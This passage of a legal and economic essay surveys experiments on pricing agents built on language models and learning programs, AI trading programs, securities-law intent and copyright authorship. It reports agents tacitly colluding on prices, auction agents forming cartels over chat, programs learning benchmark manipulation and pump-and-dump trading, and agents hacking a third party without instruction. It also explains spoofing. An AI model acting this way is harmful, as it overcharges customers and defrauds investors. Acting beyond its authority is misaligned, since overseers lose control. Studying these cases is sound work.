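If both sellers charge 1.47, neither can earn more in that round by changing its price alone. Economists use this as the competitive price, at which each seller earns about 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.337 on each. If two independent sellers both charge 1.92 and one drops to 1.66, that seller earns about 0.41 in that round, because many of the rival's customers switch. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the seller that cut its price gains about 0.07 once and then earns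 about 0.11 less in every later round. A seller that cares about later rounds therefore does better to stay at 1.92.

Researchers report the outcome as a *collusion index*:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An average profit of 0.30 gives (0.30 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.68, so the sellers have captured roughly two-thirds of the extra profit a monopolist could make. Despite its name, the index measures profit and would be the same whether or not anyone had agreed. It can also be close to zero or negative when prices are far higher than a cartel would charge, because the sellers lose so many customers.

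### Simple learning programs and petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for these experiments. It used Q-learning, a method in which each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge next, given last round's prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table after seeing the result. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other priced low for a while, and then both raised their prices again. Sethi argues that courts should treat this reaction to a price cut as a tacit agreement.

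Critics doubted that shops would use such programs, because they take so long to train. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their programs until the preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 270 years to complete that many rounds. Some economists also questioned what the programs had learned. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that later simulations produced similarly high prices because the programs had tried too few alternatives. Programs can therefore keep prices high without punishing rivals, because they haven't discovered that a price cut would be profitable.

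The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) compared local markets with two stations before and after they adopted pricing software. Margins rose after both stations had adopted it, but not when only one had. That fits the simulations, because a program's reactions to its rival can sustain a high price only if the rival reacts too. But margins cannot show how the programs kept prices high, or whether the owners had ever spoken to each other.

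### Language models in charge of the price

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, comes already trained and takes instructions in ordinary words, so the objection about training time does not apply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two sellers an agent running on GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, the agent saw its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself the round before. It did not see the formula for demand, and nobody told it that its rival was a program.

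Fish and colleagues ran two sets of instructions 21 times each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability." The second encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. A shopkeeper could have written either without meaning to collude. Agents given the first set earned close to the monopoly profit, and some charged more than a monopolist would. Those given the second averaged a price of 1.69 and a profit that works out to an index of about 0.55.

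The researchers then looked for a cause in the agents' notes, where 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affected prices, they returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set the price again. This raised the price by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also followed each other's prices, but only weakly. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, agents with the first wording cut theirs by about 0.01 in the next round, and agents with the second wording barely reacted.

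In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first wording, using GPT-5.2, a model two years newer, and set it to reason at length before each price. The average price was 1.79. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 had, but its profit was still well above the competitive level.

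### When the sellers differ

In the main experiments of Fish and colleagues, both sellers used the same model with the same instructions, which real competitors seldom do. Keppo and colleagues varied one factor at a time, using an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. They gave the agent a number for its patience, so that a patient agent valued the next round's profit at 95 per cent of this round's and a short-sighted one valued it at nothing.

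Keppo and colleagues compared every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers join, and Lee puts it at 1.33 for four. The last column below therefore uses the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
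|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The correction matters most for the result at the bottom, which looks reassuring. Keppo and colleagues concluded that five agents fail to sustain high prices, and the five never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. But 1.51 is the average of the *lowest* price on offer at the end, and even that was about 15 per cent above the competitive price. With three sellers, the price of 2.00 is exactly what a monopolist who owned all three products would charge.

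Some differences between sellers lowered prices in these runs. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices ended only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive price of 1.47, and the two never reached a stable price. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one came to follow the larger. In a further test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, differences between the agents had much less effect. Two patient agents charged 2.31, and making one of them short-sighted lowered the average only to 2.00, still above the monopoly price of 1.92.

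Lee tested what happens when rival shops use models from rival AI companies. Four sellers set prices over 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in eleven combinations, with 20 runs of each. When all four sellers used the same model, the index averaged 0.79 for Anthropic's Claude, 0.72 for Google's Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for OpenAI's GPT. GPT's negative index did not reflect competition, since its sellers' prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, above the 2.05 a monopolist would have charged.

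Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together scored 0.92, the highest of all, while a market with one seller of each averaged 0.02. Overall, mixed markets scored 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee's explanation is that Gemini always opened at 3.00 and then lowered its price, and that Gemini and Claude both nearly stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds, whatever the prices were by then. The individual comparisons are mostly too uncertain to rely on, but the starting prices were the same in every run.

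The same model can produce opposite results depending on how a shop sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Standard learning programs usually drove the price down close to cost, though some pairs needed millions of rounds. Language-model agents that set a price every round, after reading both sellers' full price history, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries of their own results, and set probabilities for their prices every 25 rounds, ended near the competitive price. In follow-up tests in the standard market, the largest single changes came from hiding the rival's prices and from replacing the full history with a summary. This only partly supports the RealPage settlement's limits on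 shared data, because a rival's prices in a shop window or on a website are public.

The same experiments suggest why shops might buy such agents without wanting high prices. Over 2,000 rounds against four kinds of standard learning program, the agent that worked from summaries took about 71 per cent of the industry's profit, mostly by undercutting them. Against a simple rule that raised its price after every sale, the agent that saw the full record matched the rule's price from the third round, and both reached the highest permitted price by round 21. It would be similarly easy to lead Schwartz's copying tools to higher prices.

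### Attempts to bring the prices down

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with a DeepSeek model and found a weaker effect. Agents given the first wording still priced above the competitive level, but those given the wording about lower prices ended slightly below it. Garra then tested three remedies on the first wording, with seven runs of each. Garra's index, which uses prices instead of profits, was 0.57 before any remedy. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24. Deducting expected damages, which grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, from the profit shown to the agent reduced it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive price reduced it to −0.37, below the competitive level.

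Experiments conflict on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, and in three of four pairings the price fell almost to cost. By Lee's account, sellers in *Institutional AI* (2026) chose quantities instead of prices, and outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban written into the instructions did not. The models, markets and wording all differed, so it is hard to say which explains the disagreement. An instruction not to collude is good evidence of the firm's intentions, but little evidence of what the agent then charged.

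### What a court could conclude about one firm

These markets are much simpler than real retail markets. Costs never change, each seller has a single product, and no manager overrules the program when sales fall. Apart from Garra's random seller, no new seller enters when prices are high. Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived random changes in demand and a difference in quality between the products, but they did not test the entry of a new competitor.

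The pricing experiments also block all messages between sellers, so they probably understate how much agents would collude. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* covers the harder case that Hovenkamp's reader raised, using simulated auctions with an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels, and one proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round.

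The experiments show that the kettle sellers could in practice end up with parallel high prices without any agreement. That mostly helps defendants, because it makes such prices even weaker evidence of an agreement. The Third Circuit said it could think of no explanation but collusion for the casino-hotels' confidence. That remark would be harder to defend if each hotel had bought its own language-model agent, but the hotels shared one vendor, so these results do not answer the claim about pooled data.

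The experiments do not show that any particular firm's program kept prices high. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek sellers scored 0.24 among themselves and 0.87 when they competed against Gemini sellers, with the same instructions. An expert testing a defendant's agent would need its exact model, its instructions and the form in which it received past prices, as well as the same details for each rival's agent. The model may no longer exist by the time of the test. Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed a model between two batches of runs collected on consecutive days.

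Sethi's proposed test, which looks for retaliation after a price cut, would also miss some of the markets with the highest prices. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 per cent, although their markets were among the most profitable for sellers. A test of price levels would detect these markets, but it would not test for agreement.

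Blaming the firm whose program raised the price would also be awkward, because that firm may gain less than its rival. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept the price up at 1.85, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and earned considerably more. A court would have trouble blaming the firm that earned more, too, since it had undercut its rival.

Fish and colleagues describe a cautious merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it will lead the shop into collusion with other sellers. They reproduce GPT-4's reply from October 2024, which began "No, I won't help you collude". Several merchants could each get that answer, let it set their prices in good faith, and end up charging well above the competitive price without any of them doing anything suspicious.

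## Intent to manipulate or deceive in securities law

A merchant who in good faith lets a language model set prices has a strong defence to a price-fixing claim, because nobody made a bargain with a rival. American securities law often depends instead on the state of mind of whoever traded or spoke. A claimant has to show that a person had the required state of mind, and if a program did the trading, perhaps nobody did.

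### What scienter requires

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids manipulative or deceptive devices in connection with buying or selling securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote Rule 10b-5 under that section in 1942. The rule bans schemes to defraud, false statements of important facts, and omissions that make a statement misleading.

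In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), investors sued an accounting firm under Section 10(b) for carelessly failing to notice that the head of a client company was stealing from them. The Supreme Court held that carelessness was not enough and that the investors had to show *scienter*, "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud."

The Court left open whether recklessness was enough, and the federal appeals courts have since accepted it in some form. Under their usual definition, a defendant is reckless only if the conduct was an extreme departure from ordinary care and the danger of misleading investors was so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. A trader who should have seen the danger but didn't is only negligent.

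Private claimants also have to make much of this case before they can obtain evidence from the defendant. Under a 1995 statute, their complaint must state facts that support a strong inference of scienter, and *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) requires that inference to be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Almost any firm with a learning program can offer the innocent explanation that it did not expect what the program did.

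In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC, like private investors, must prove scienter under Section 10(b), but that it can use two parts of another statute, the Securities Act of 1933, against people who were merely negligent in offering or selling securities. The SEC could therefore bring some cases that investors could not over a firm's carelessness with a program.

### The same orders with different purposes

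Manipulators often use real orders and say nothing false. Section 9(a)(2) of the 1934 Act forbids a series of trades that pushes a share's price up or down if the purpose is to induce others to trade. Any large purchase tends to raise the price, so purpose separates a manipulator from an ordinary big buyer.

Purpose matters even more for spoofing. The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, defines it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is filled. Suppose a share trades at $10.00, and a trader who wants to buy 500 shares cheaply first places an order to sell 20,000 at $10.02. Other traders see heavy supply and lower their prices. The trader buys the 500 shares at $9.98 and cancels the large order. The exchange's records could contain the same entries if a fund manager really wanted to sell 20,000 shares but changed their mind when the price slipped, and a colleague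 on another desk happened to buy 500.

The law firm Willkie (2019) objected to distinguishing orders by a trader's secret intent, even for human traders. It argued that an order on the open market can deceive only if it creates an artificial price, one that misrepresents the value of the underlying product. The argument favors traders, but it might help claimants when a program places the orders, because a price can be artificial whatever anyone intended. However, the claimant would then have to prove what the price should have been, which is also hard, and Congress defined spoofing by intent anyway.

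### Programs that learned to move prices

Simulations show that a program can learn manipulative trading without a person describing the strategy to it. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market whose trades determine a benchmark, a published figure that contracts use to decide who pays whom. Banks manipulated one such benchmark, the interest rate LIBOR, in a scandal that broke in 2011. In the simulation, one trader held outside investments whose value depended on the benchmark, while many others had no stake in it and followed simple fixed strategies. The first trader used either a similarly simple strategy or one that a program developed through deep reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that bring a higher reward.

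The manipulator earned less in the market but more than made up for it on its outside investments. For example, if a contract gains $50,000 in value for every cent the benchmark rises, a trader who loses $30,000 by overpaying for shares and lifts the benchmark by one cent is $20,000 better off. In the simulation, the traders as a group gained less from the market when there was manipulation. On natural assumptions, outsiders holding the other side of the benchmark contracts also lost.

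If a person knowingly traded at a loss while holding such a contract, the loss would be strong evidence of purpose, since few honest motives explain it. A program's recorded losses, however, show only that its reward counted the contract. A claimant would do better to ask who chose that reward and whether they saw the danger. The experiment does not show how often this would happen at a real bank, because the researchers deliberately built in the incentive.

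In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) gave their trading program no outside stake. It had 21 chances to trade and had to begin and end with no shares, so it could profit only from its own effect on the price. They assumed that large orders move prices less than proportionately, as studies of individual trades have found. In their main setting, an order ten times as large moved the price only about 1.26 times as far. A trader can exploit this by buying in many small lots, each of which raises the price, and then selling in a few large lots, which lower it only a few times. They call this a pump and dump, although in securities law that term usually means promoting a share with false claims and then selling it.

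The program found profitable versions of the strategy without being given the formula for prices, even from fairly limited data. It also beat a conventional method that had the correct formula but had to estimate the numbers in it. When prices were very volatile for other reasons, neither method found a profitable strategy, and when they were calm, the conventional method did better. The simulated price always followed the same formula, but real traders might notice the pattern and stop responding to it.

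### Programs that stopped competing

The trading programs studied in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) did nothing that looks deceptive. In the paper's model, several speculators know what an asset is worth, other people trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of their orders. The more of an underpriced asset a speculator buys, the closer the price moves to the asset's true value and the less the speculator earns on each share.

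A simplified case with two speculators shows why both earn more by holding back. Say the asset is worth $12 and starts at $10, the price rises by one cent for every share they buy, and both pay the final price. If each buys 50 shares, the price ends at $11 and each earns $50. If one buys 75 while the other buys 50, the first earns about $56 and the second $37.50. If each buys the amount that maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, each buys about 67 and earns about $44.

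Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs as speculators, the type that Calvano and colleagues had used for shop prices. The programs learned to hold back on trading, and earned more than competing speculators would. In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the last price showed whether every program had held back. After a modest price movement, the programs continued to hold back. After a large one, they traded aggressively for a while, which punished any program that had not held back.

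In noisier markets, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in their learning, which the economists call "artificial stupidity". A program that trades aggressively will sometimes lose heavily through bad luck. It then lowers its estimate of that choice's value and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the program repeats the choice and later results correct the estimate. All the programs end up trading cautiously, and all of them profit from one another's caution.

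In either case, prices carried less information and the market became less liquid. In an interview for Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein explained that in calm markets the profits come mainly from investors who ignore news, such as retail investors who trade on patterns in past prices, while in noisy markets they come mainly from people who trade at random.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word collusion, which suggests a secret agreement, and asked how there can be wrongdoing without intent. This seems right about Section 10(b), and intent is not the only difficulty, because the programs made no false statements and placed only genuine orders. A person who decided alone to buy 50 shares instead of 75 would deceive nobody, whatever the motive. Dou and colleagues note that the Sherman Act also applies to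 financial markets, but their programs made no agreement either.

### Whose state of mind?

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, examined the problem in a 2026 Law360 series, *Agentic AI and securities law*. In "The vanishing defendant", he argued that an AI agent pursuing goals for long periods without human direction conflicts with a legal system that depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why." The next article, "The machine as a manipulator", applied this argument to market manipulation, a doctrine that Hall thinks has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market.

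The possible defendants can usually be identified, because somebody built the program, somebody put up the money, and the broker knows whose account placed each order. But each defendant may have known too little to have intended to manipulate or deceive anyone.

The developer of a general-purpose model knows that customers may trade with it, and can read that programs trained for profit sometimes learn to manipulate prices, but this is far from knowing that one customer's agent is placing orders it will cancel. A developer who tests a trading agent in simulation, watches it spoof and sells it anyway faces much greater legal risk. The SEC can pursue people who knowingly or recklessly help someone else break the securities laws, but it must show that the other person broke them. Private investors cannot sue under Section 10(b) for such help.

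A trading firm knows more, because it chooses the program's goal and sees all its orders. A firm that asked only for profit may still be honestly surprised by what the program does, like the designer in Bathaee's example of "effect intent". But once a compliance officer has read an alert that the program keeps cancelling large orders just after a small order on the other side goes through, the officer knows of the danger, and letting the program keep running starts to look reckless. If the monitoring software sends thousands of alerts a day and the officer closes them unread, a court might call that reckless or merely negligent.

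In April 2026 the law firm Ropes & Gray recommended that financial institutions document what the users of AI trading tools intend and regularly audit how the tools trade. Records of intent would help an honest firm, but an audit that finds a manipulative pattern also gives the firm knowledge of it. The scienter requirement therefore gives firms a reason not to audit, since a firm that never does may be safer under Section 10(b) unless the danger was obvious.

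Retail customers can now use trading agents too. Robinhood's Agentic Trading lets a customer connect another company's AI agent to a separate brokerage account, according to a July 2026 LexBlog post by lawyers at Husch Blackwell. The customer can approve each trade beforehand or let the agent act alone. Under Robinhood's terms, the agent's investment decisions count as the customer's, and customers "assume all risk" for its trades.

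The Husch Blackwell lawyers think this wording suggests that customers are responsible even for legal violations. But a contract between a customer and a broker can only settle which of them bears a loss, and can't give the customer an intent to deceive other investors. A customer who approves every trade sees ordinary-looking orders and may miss the pattern, and one who has switched approval off may see only the account balance. Intent would be easy to prove if the customer had told the agent to make it look as if everyone was selling and a record of the conversation had been kept.

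Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress writing with five colleagues, asked the SEC in June what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors. They pointed out that brokers offering this service disclaim any control, supervision, monitoring or auditing of the agents. If the broker doesn't monitor the agent, the customer can't see the trading pattern, and the developer can't see the account, then the facts that would amount to scienter if one person knew them are spread among the three parties or known to none of them. Whether a court may combine what each party knows is a question of attribution.

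Hall returned to the subject in September, after OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction in an attack involving the AI company Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he asked how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person was behind a financial crime. In "Who is the adviser?", the last article of the series, he wrote that he wants Congress to act promptly, rather than have regulators bring enforcement cases and see what courts decide, as they did with cryptocurrency.

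### Opinions that came from a model

Securities law also covers what people tell investors. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) considers a trading program that uses a language model to post messages where other traders will read them. A false post is an ordinary false statement, and the remaining difficulty is proving that someone knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

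An opinion is untrue if the speaker doesn't hold it, and even an honest opinion can mislead if it omits facts about its basis. The second rule, which Bathaee applied to his bank, comes from *Omnicare* (2015), in which a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court's example of a misleading opinion was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

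The executives of a bank like the one in Bathaee's example can sincerely believe a model's valuation without knowing how the model reached it, much as they might trust a surveyor. Investors would expect the bank to have checked the model, perhaps by comparing its past valuations with the prices houses later sold for, and the bank either has a record of such checks or doesn't. Bathaee's question of whether the model gave any weight to floor area may be unanswerable, but it matters less unless the bank implied something about floor area.

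If full disclosure shows that the bank never tested the model, that helps the investor, whose complaint is that the bank had no basis for what it said. A claim under Rule 10b-5 would still require scienter, but executives usually know whether they ordered any tests.

The hardest case is a company whose AI agent writes and publishes "we believe" statements that no employee reads. Nobody holds the stated belief, so the statement is arguably untrue from the start. A court could also find the company reckless because it knowingly let the agent publish unread statements in its name. How obvious the danger was would depend on the agent's earlier record.

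### Liability without a guilty mind

American regulators often avoid the question of intent by asking how well a firm supervised its trading. Under a 2010 SEC rule, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and breaches of trading rules. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight Capital without having to show that anyone there meant to disrupt the market. In August 2012, Knight's faulty software sent more than four million orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million and paid a $12 million penalty.

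Two other provisions may not avoid the question. The SEC can punish a broker for failing to supervise, but the 1934 Act describes this as failing to supervise another *person* who commits a violation. Section 20(a) of the Act makes anyone who controls a violator liable as well, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. It too requires a liable person under the defendant's control, so it would not apply if a program manipulated the market and no employee had scienter.

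Regulators' statements in 2026 have mostly concerned supervision. On 27 January FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, published observations on AI agents. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists agents acting beyond their intended authority among the risks FINRA identified. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where a person should review an agent's work and how to track and restrict its actions.

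The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, still treats spoofing as an enforcement priority. But its enforcement director, David Miller, has said that the "era of regulation by enforcement is over", as Clifford Chance (2026) reported in April. This makes a test case over an autonomous program less likely. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing duties cover AI, without explaining how the intent requirements apply to autonomous systems. In July 2026 the Husch Blackwell lawyers were still waiting for CFTC guidance or an enforcement action to settle that question.

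European law starts from the effect on the market. Article 12 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation to include any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that secures an abnormal or artificial price or manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. The article mentions algorithmic trading and the cancelling of orders. A national regulator can act on this definition without proving intent, although the EU's separate criminal rules do require it.

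Under the Regulation, the owner of the program that traded at a loss to lift a benchmark would be in breach even if the owner had not expected the trades. The owner of a program that repeatedly placed and withdrew large orders would probably be in breach too, since the Regulation lists orders withdrawn before execution among the signs of manipulation. The programs in the experiment by Dou and colleagues are harder to bring under the Regulation, because an order smaller than it might have been is still a genuine order.

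*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) finds significant gaps in the EU's rules. It distinguishes autonomous misconduct by an AI system from deliberate misuse by people, unintended side effects, and manipulation in which the AI system is the victim. It considers the prohibition too uncertain and enforcement too fragmented, and proposes a more "harm-centric" definition of manipulation.

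Part of the uncertainty comes from an exception. A trader whose orders gave a misleading signal can escape liability by establishing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Purpose therefore still matters, but the trader has to prove that it was legitimate. A fund manager who withdrew a large order could produce an email explaining the change of mind. A firm whose program learned on its own to withdraw orders might have no reason to give except that doing so made money.

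## Human authorship in copyright

When nobody can prove an agreement or an intent to deceive, the person who used the AI system usually escapes liability. In copyright law, the same failure of proof can deprive that person of a right. Copyright lets the author of a picture, book or song stop others from copying it, but American law grants it only if the author is human. If a picture has no human author, a shop can print it on mugs without infringing any copyright in it. The person who relied on AI usually has to prove human authorship.

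### A picture that nobody claimed to have made

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler asked the U.S. Copyright Office to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine." The Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter.

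In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so the court looked at how the Act uses the word. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, which implies that an author can own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The court thought that these provisions, read together, make sense only if authors are human, though it accepted that none of them alone defines an author. A childless person can write a book, for example, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote copyrighted books that the law did not allow them to own.

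Thaler pointed out that a company can be the author of what its employees create. The court answered that under the Act the employer is only "considered the author". This rule attributes authorship to the company and transfers to it a right that began with a human creator. It could not help Thaler, because there was no human authorship to transfer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case*, 2026).

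A commentator in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* called the dispute "an easy case" because Thaler had conceded the decisive fact. He confirmed to the Copyright Office that an AI system had generated the picture autonomously, so on his own account it had no human author. He first claimed authorship in court, arguing that he had built and instructed the machine, but by then it was too late to raise the point.

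The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves most people who use AI unaffected. The court wrote that the author of a work made with AI can be the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI, but it did not decide how much that person must contribute.

### The applicant who says nothing

Thaler could have named himself as the author and left out the machine, and nothing in the picture would have shown otherwise. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it, as it explained in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later lawsuit. Applicants must disclose and exclude AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, but the Office seldom has an independent way to check.

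The brief comes from a case about Jason Allen, whose picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen's application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned from news coverage that he had used Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions, or *prompts*, into images. The Office also learned late about the use of AI in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. According to Managing IP's *Why there's hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling*, it registered the book in September 2022 and began proceedings to cancel the registration in October. Journalists don't report on how most pictures are made, so the Office can't usually learn about AI use from news coverage.

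Staying silent about the use of AI has a further advantage. Copyright exists without registration, but American authors generally need to register before they can sue. If they register within five years of publishing the work, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. Someone who copied the work then has to produce evidence that a machine made it.

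The penalties apply only to applicants who know that they are giving false information. Such an applicant can be fined up to $2,500 for misstating an important fact, and a court can disregard the certificate if the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an applicant who makes an honest mistake about the law does not have the required knowledge. An illustrator who believes that typing 300 prompts made her the author may therefore keep her certificate, although the person she sues can still dispute her authorship. Proving that an applicant lied requires evidence of state of mind, which is already scarce in securities cases.

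The finished work rarely shows whether a person or an AI created it. A person can trace a generated drawing by hand or retype a generated story, and an image generator can imitate pencil. Programs called AI detectors estimate whether a machine produced a text or image, but they make mistakes. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its detector, which had caught only 26 per cent of AI-written passages in a test and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. Newer detectors do better, but if half a million people applied to register entirely human work, a detector that was wrong 1 per cent of the time would still wrongly flag 5,000 of them.

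Even a perfect AI detector could not establish authorship, which depends on who decided what the work would contain. A novelist who has a model correct the spelling in her finished chapter is still its author, even though the model produced the final file.

The records behind the work are better evidence, and a court can order a party to produce them. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* describes such an order in the lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. brought against Midjourney for alleged copying. The studios had to give Midjourney some data about their own use of AI. If a silent applicant's account with an image generator still holds the original picture, its date and the prompts, authorship is difficult to prove but not unprovable. The same is true if no records survive but the applicant is alive and remembers, since truthful testimony would settle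 the question.

Authorship becomes unprovable when there are no records and nobody remembers how a work was made. Suppose a furniture company owns 10,000 catalogue drawings from freelancers, some of whom used image generators. Nobody kept drafts, and the freelancers have died or can't recall which drawings they made by hand. If the company registered the drawings in time, the presumption of validity gives it rights over pictures that machines may have made. If it didn't, it has to prove human authorship and may lose rights in pictures that people drew. The evidence about the drawings is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the date of registration.

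### Prompts, selection and editing

Most disputes concern works that a person and a program both contributed to. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the Copyright Office said that using AI as an aid does not affect copyright, and that a human author's own expression remains protected when it appears alongside generated material. For example, a film with AI-generated special effects is copyrightable even if the effects on their own are not, according to a passage quoted in The TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*. Writing prompts is not enough for copyright by itself, because it gives the user too little control over the result.

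This conclusion rests on the distinction between ideas, which anyone may use, and the particular way someone expresses them. A person who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare has supplied an idea, and the program then chooses the rhymes and the words. The Office compares the user to an art collector who commissions a painting, and who isn't the painter even after giving general directions and rejecting several attempts. In the Office's view, trying again doesn't make the user an author, because it is only "re-rolling" the dice. The Copyright Alliance explains in *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* that merely adopting a result they like doesn't make users authors either.

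Allen is challenging this reasoning in a federal court in Colorado. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced four images, and he could ask for variations on one of them. He accepted an image, enlarged it, fixed flaws and details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program. The Office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the image Midjourney had generated, but he refused and claimed the whole picture.

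Allen argues that the Copyright Act does not limit the tools an author may use, and that his hundreds of revisions gave him creative control, according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). He also compares himself to a photographer, who can own the copyright in a lucky shot. The Copyright Office replies that photographers own only what reflects their decisions, such as the pose and the lighting, and that nothing indicates that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last. It also notes that Midjourney responded to the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" with twelve green pottery owls that had different shapes, shades and eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several whose ears stood up and at least one that looked unhappy.

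The owls are good evidence about three-word prompts but weaker evidence about Allen's, which the Office never saw. He declined to disclose them, saying that this would be like explaining a magic trick, and only listed the subjects they covered, including tone, colour and composition. The Office is right that any written description of a complex image leaves out many details, which the program must fill in, but photographers also leave many details to chance, so the difference is one of degree. The refusal of Allen's application is easier to defend than a rule that no prompt could ever be enough. Barry Sookman, a copyright lawyer, criticised the part of the report that sets out that rule in *Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (2025).

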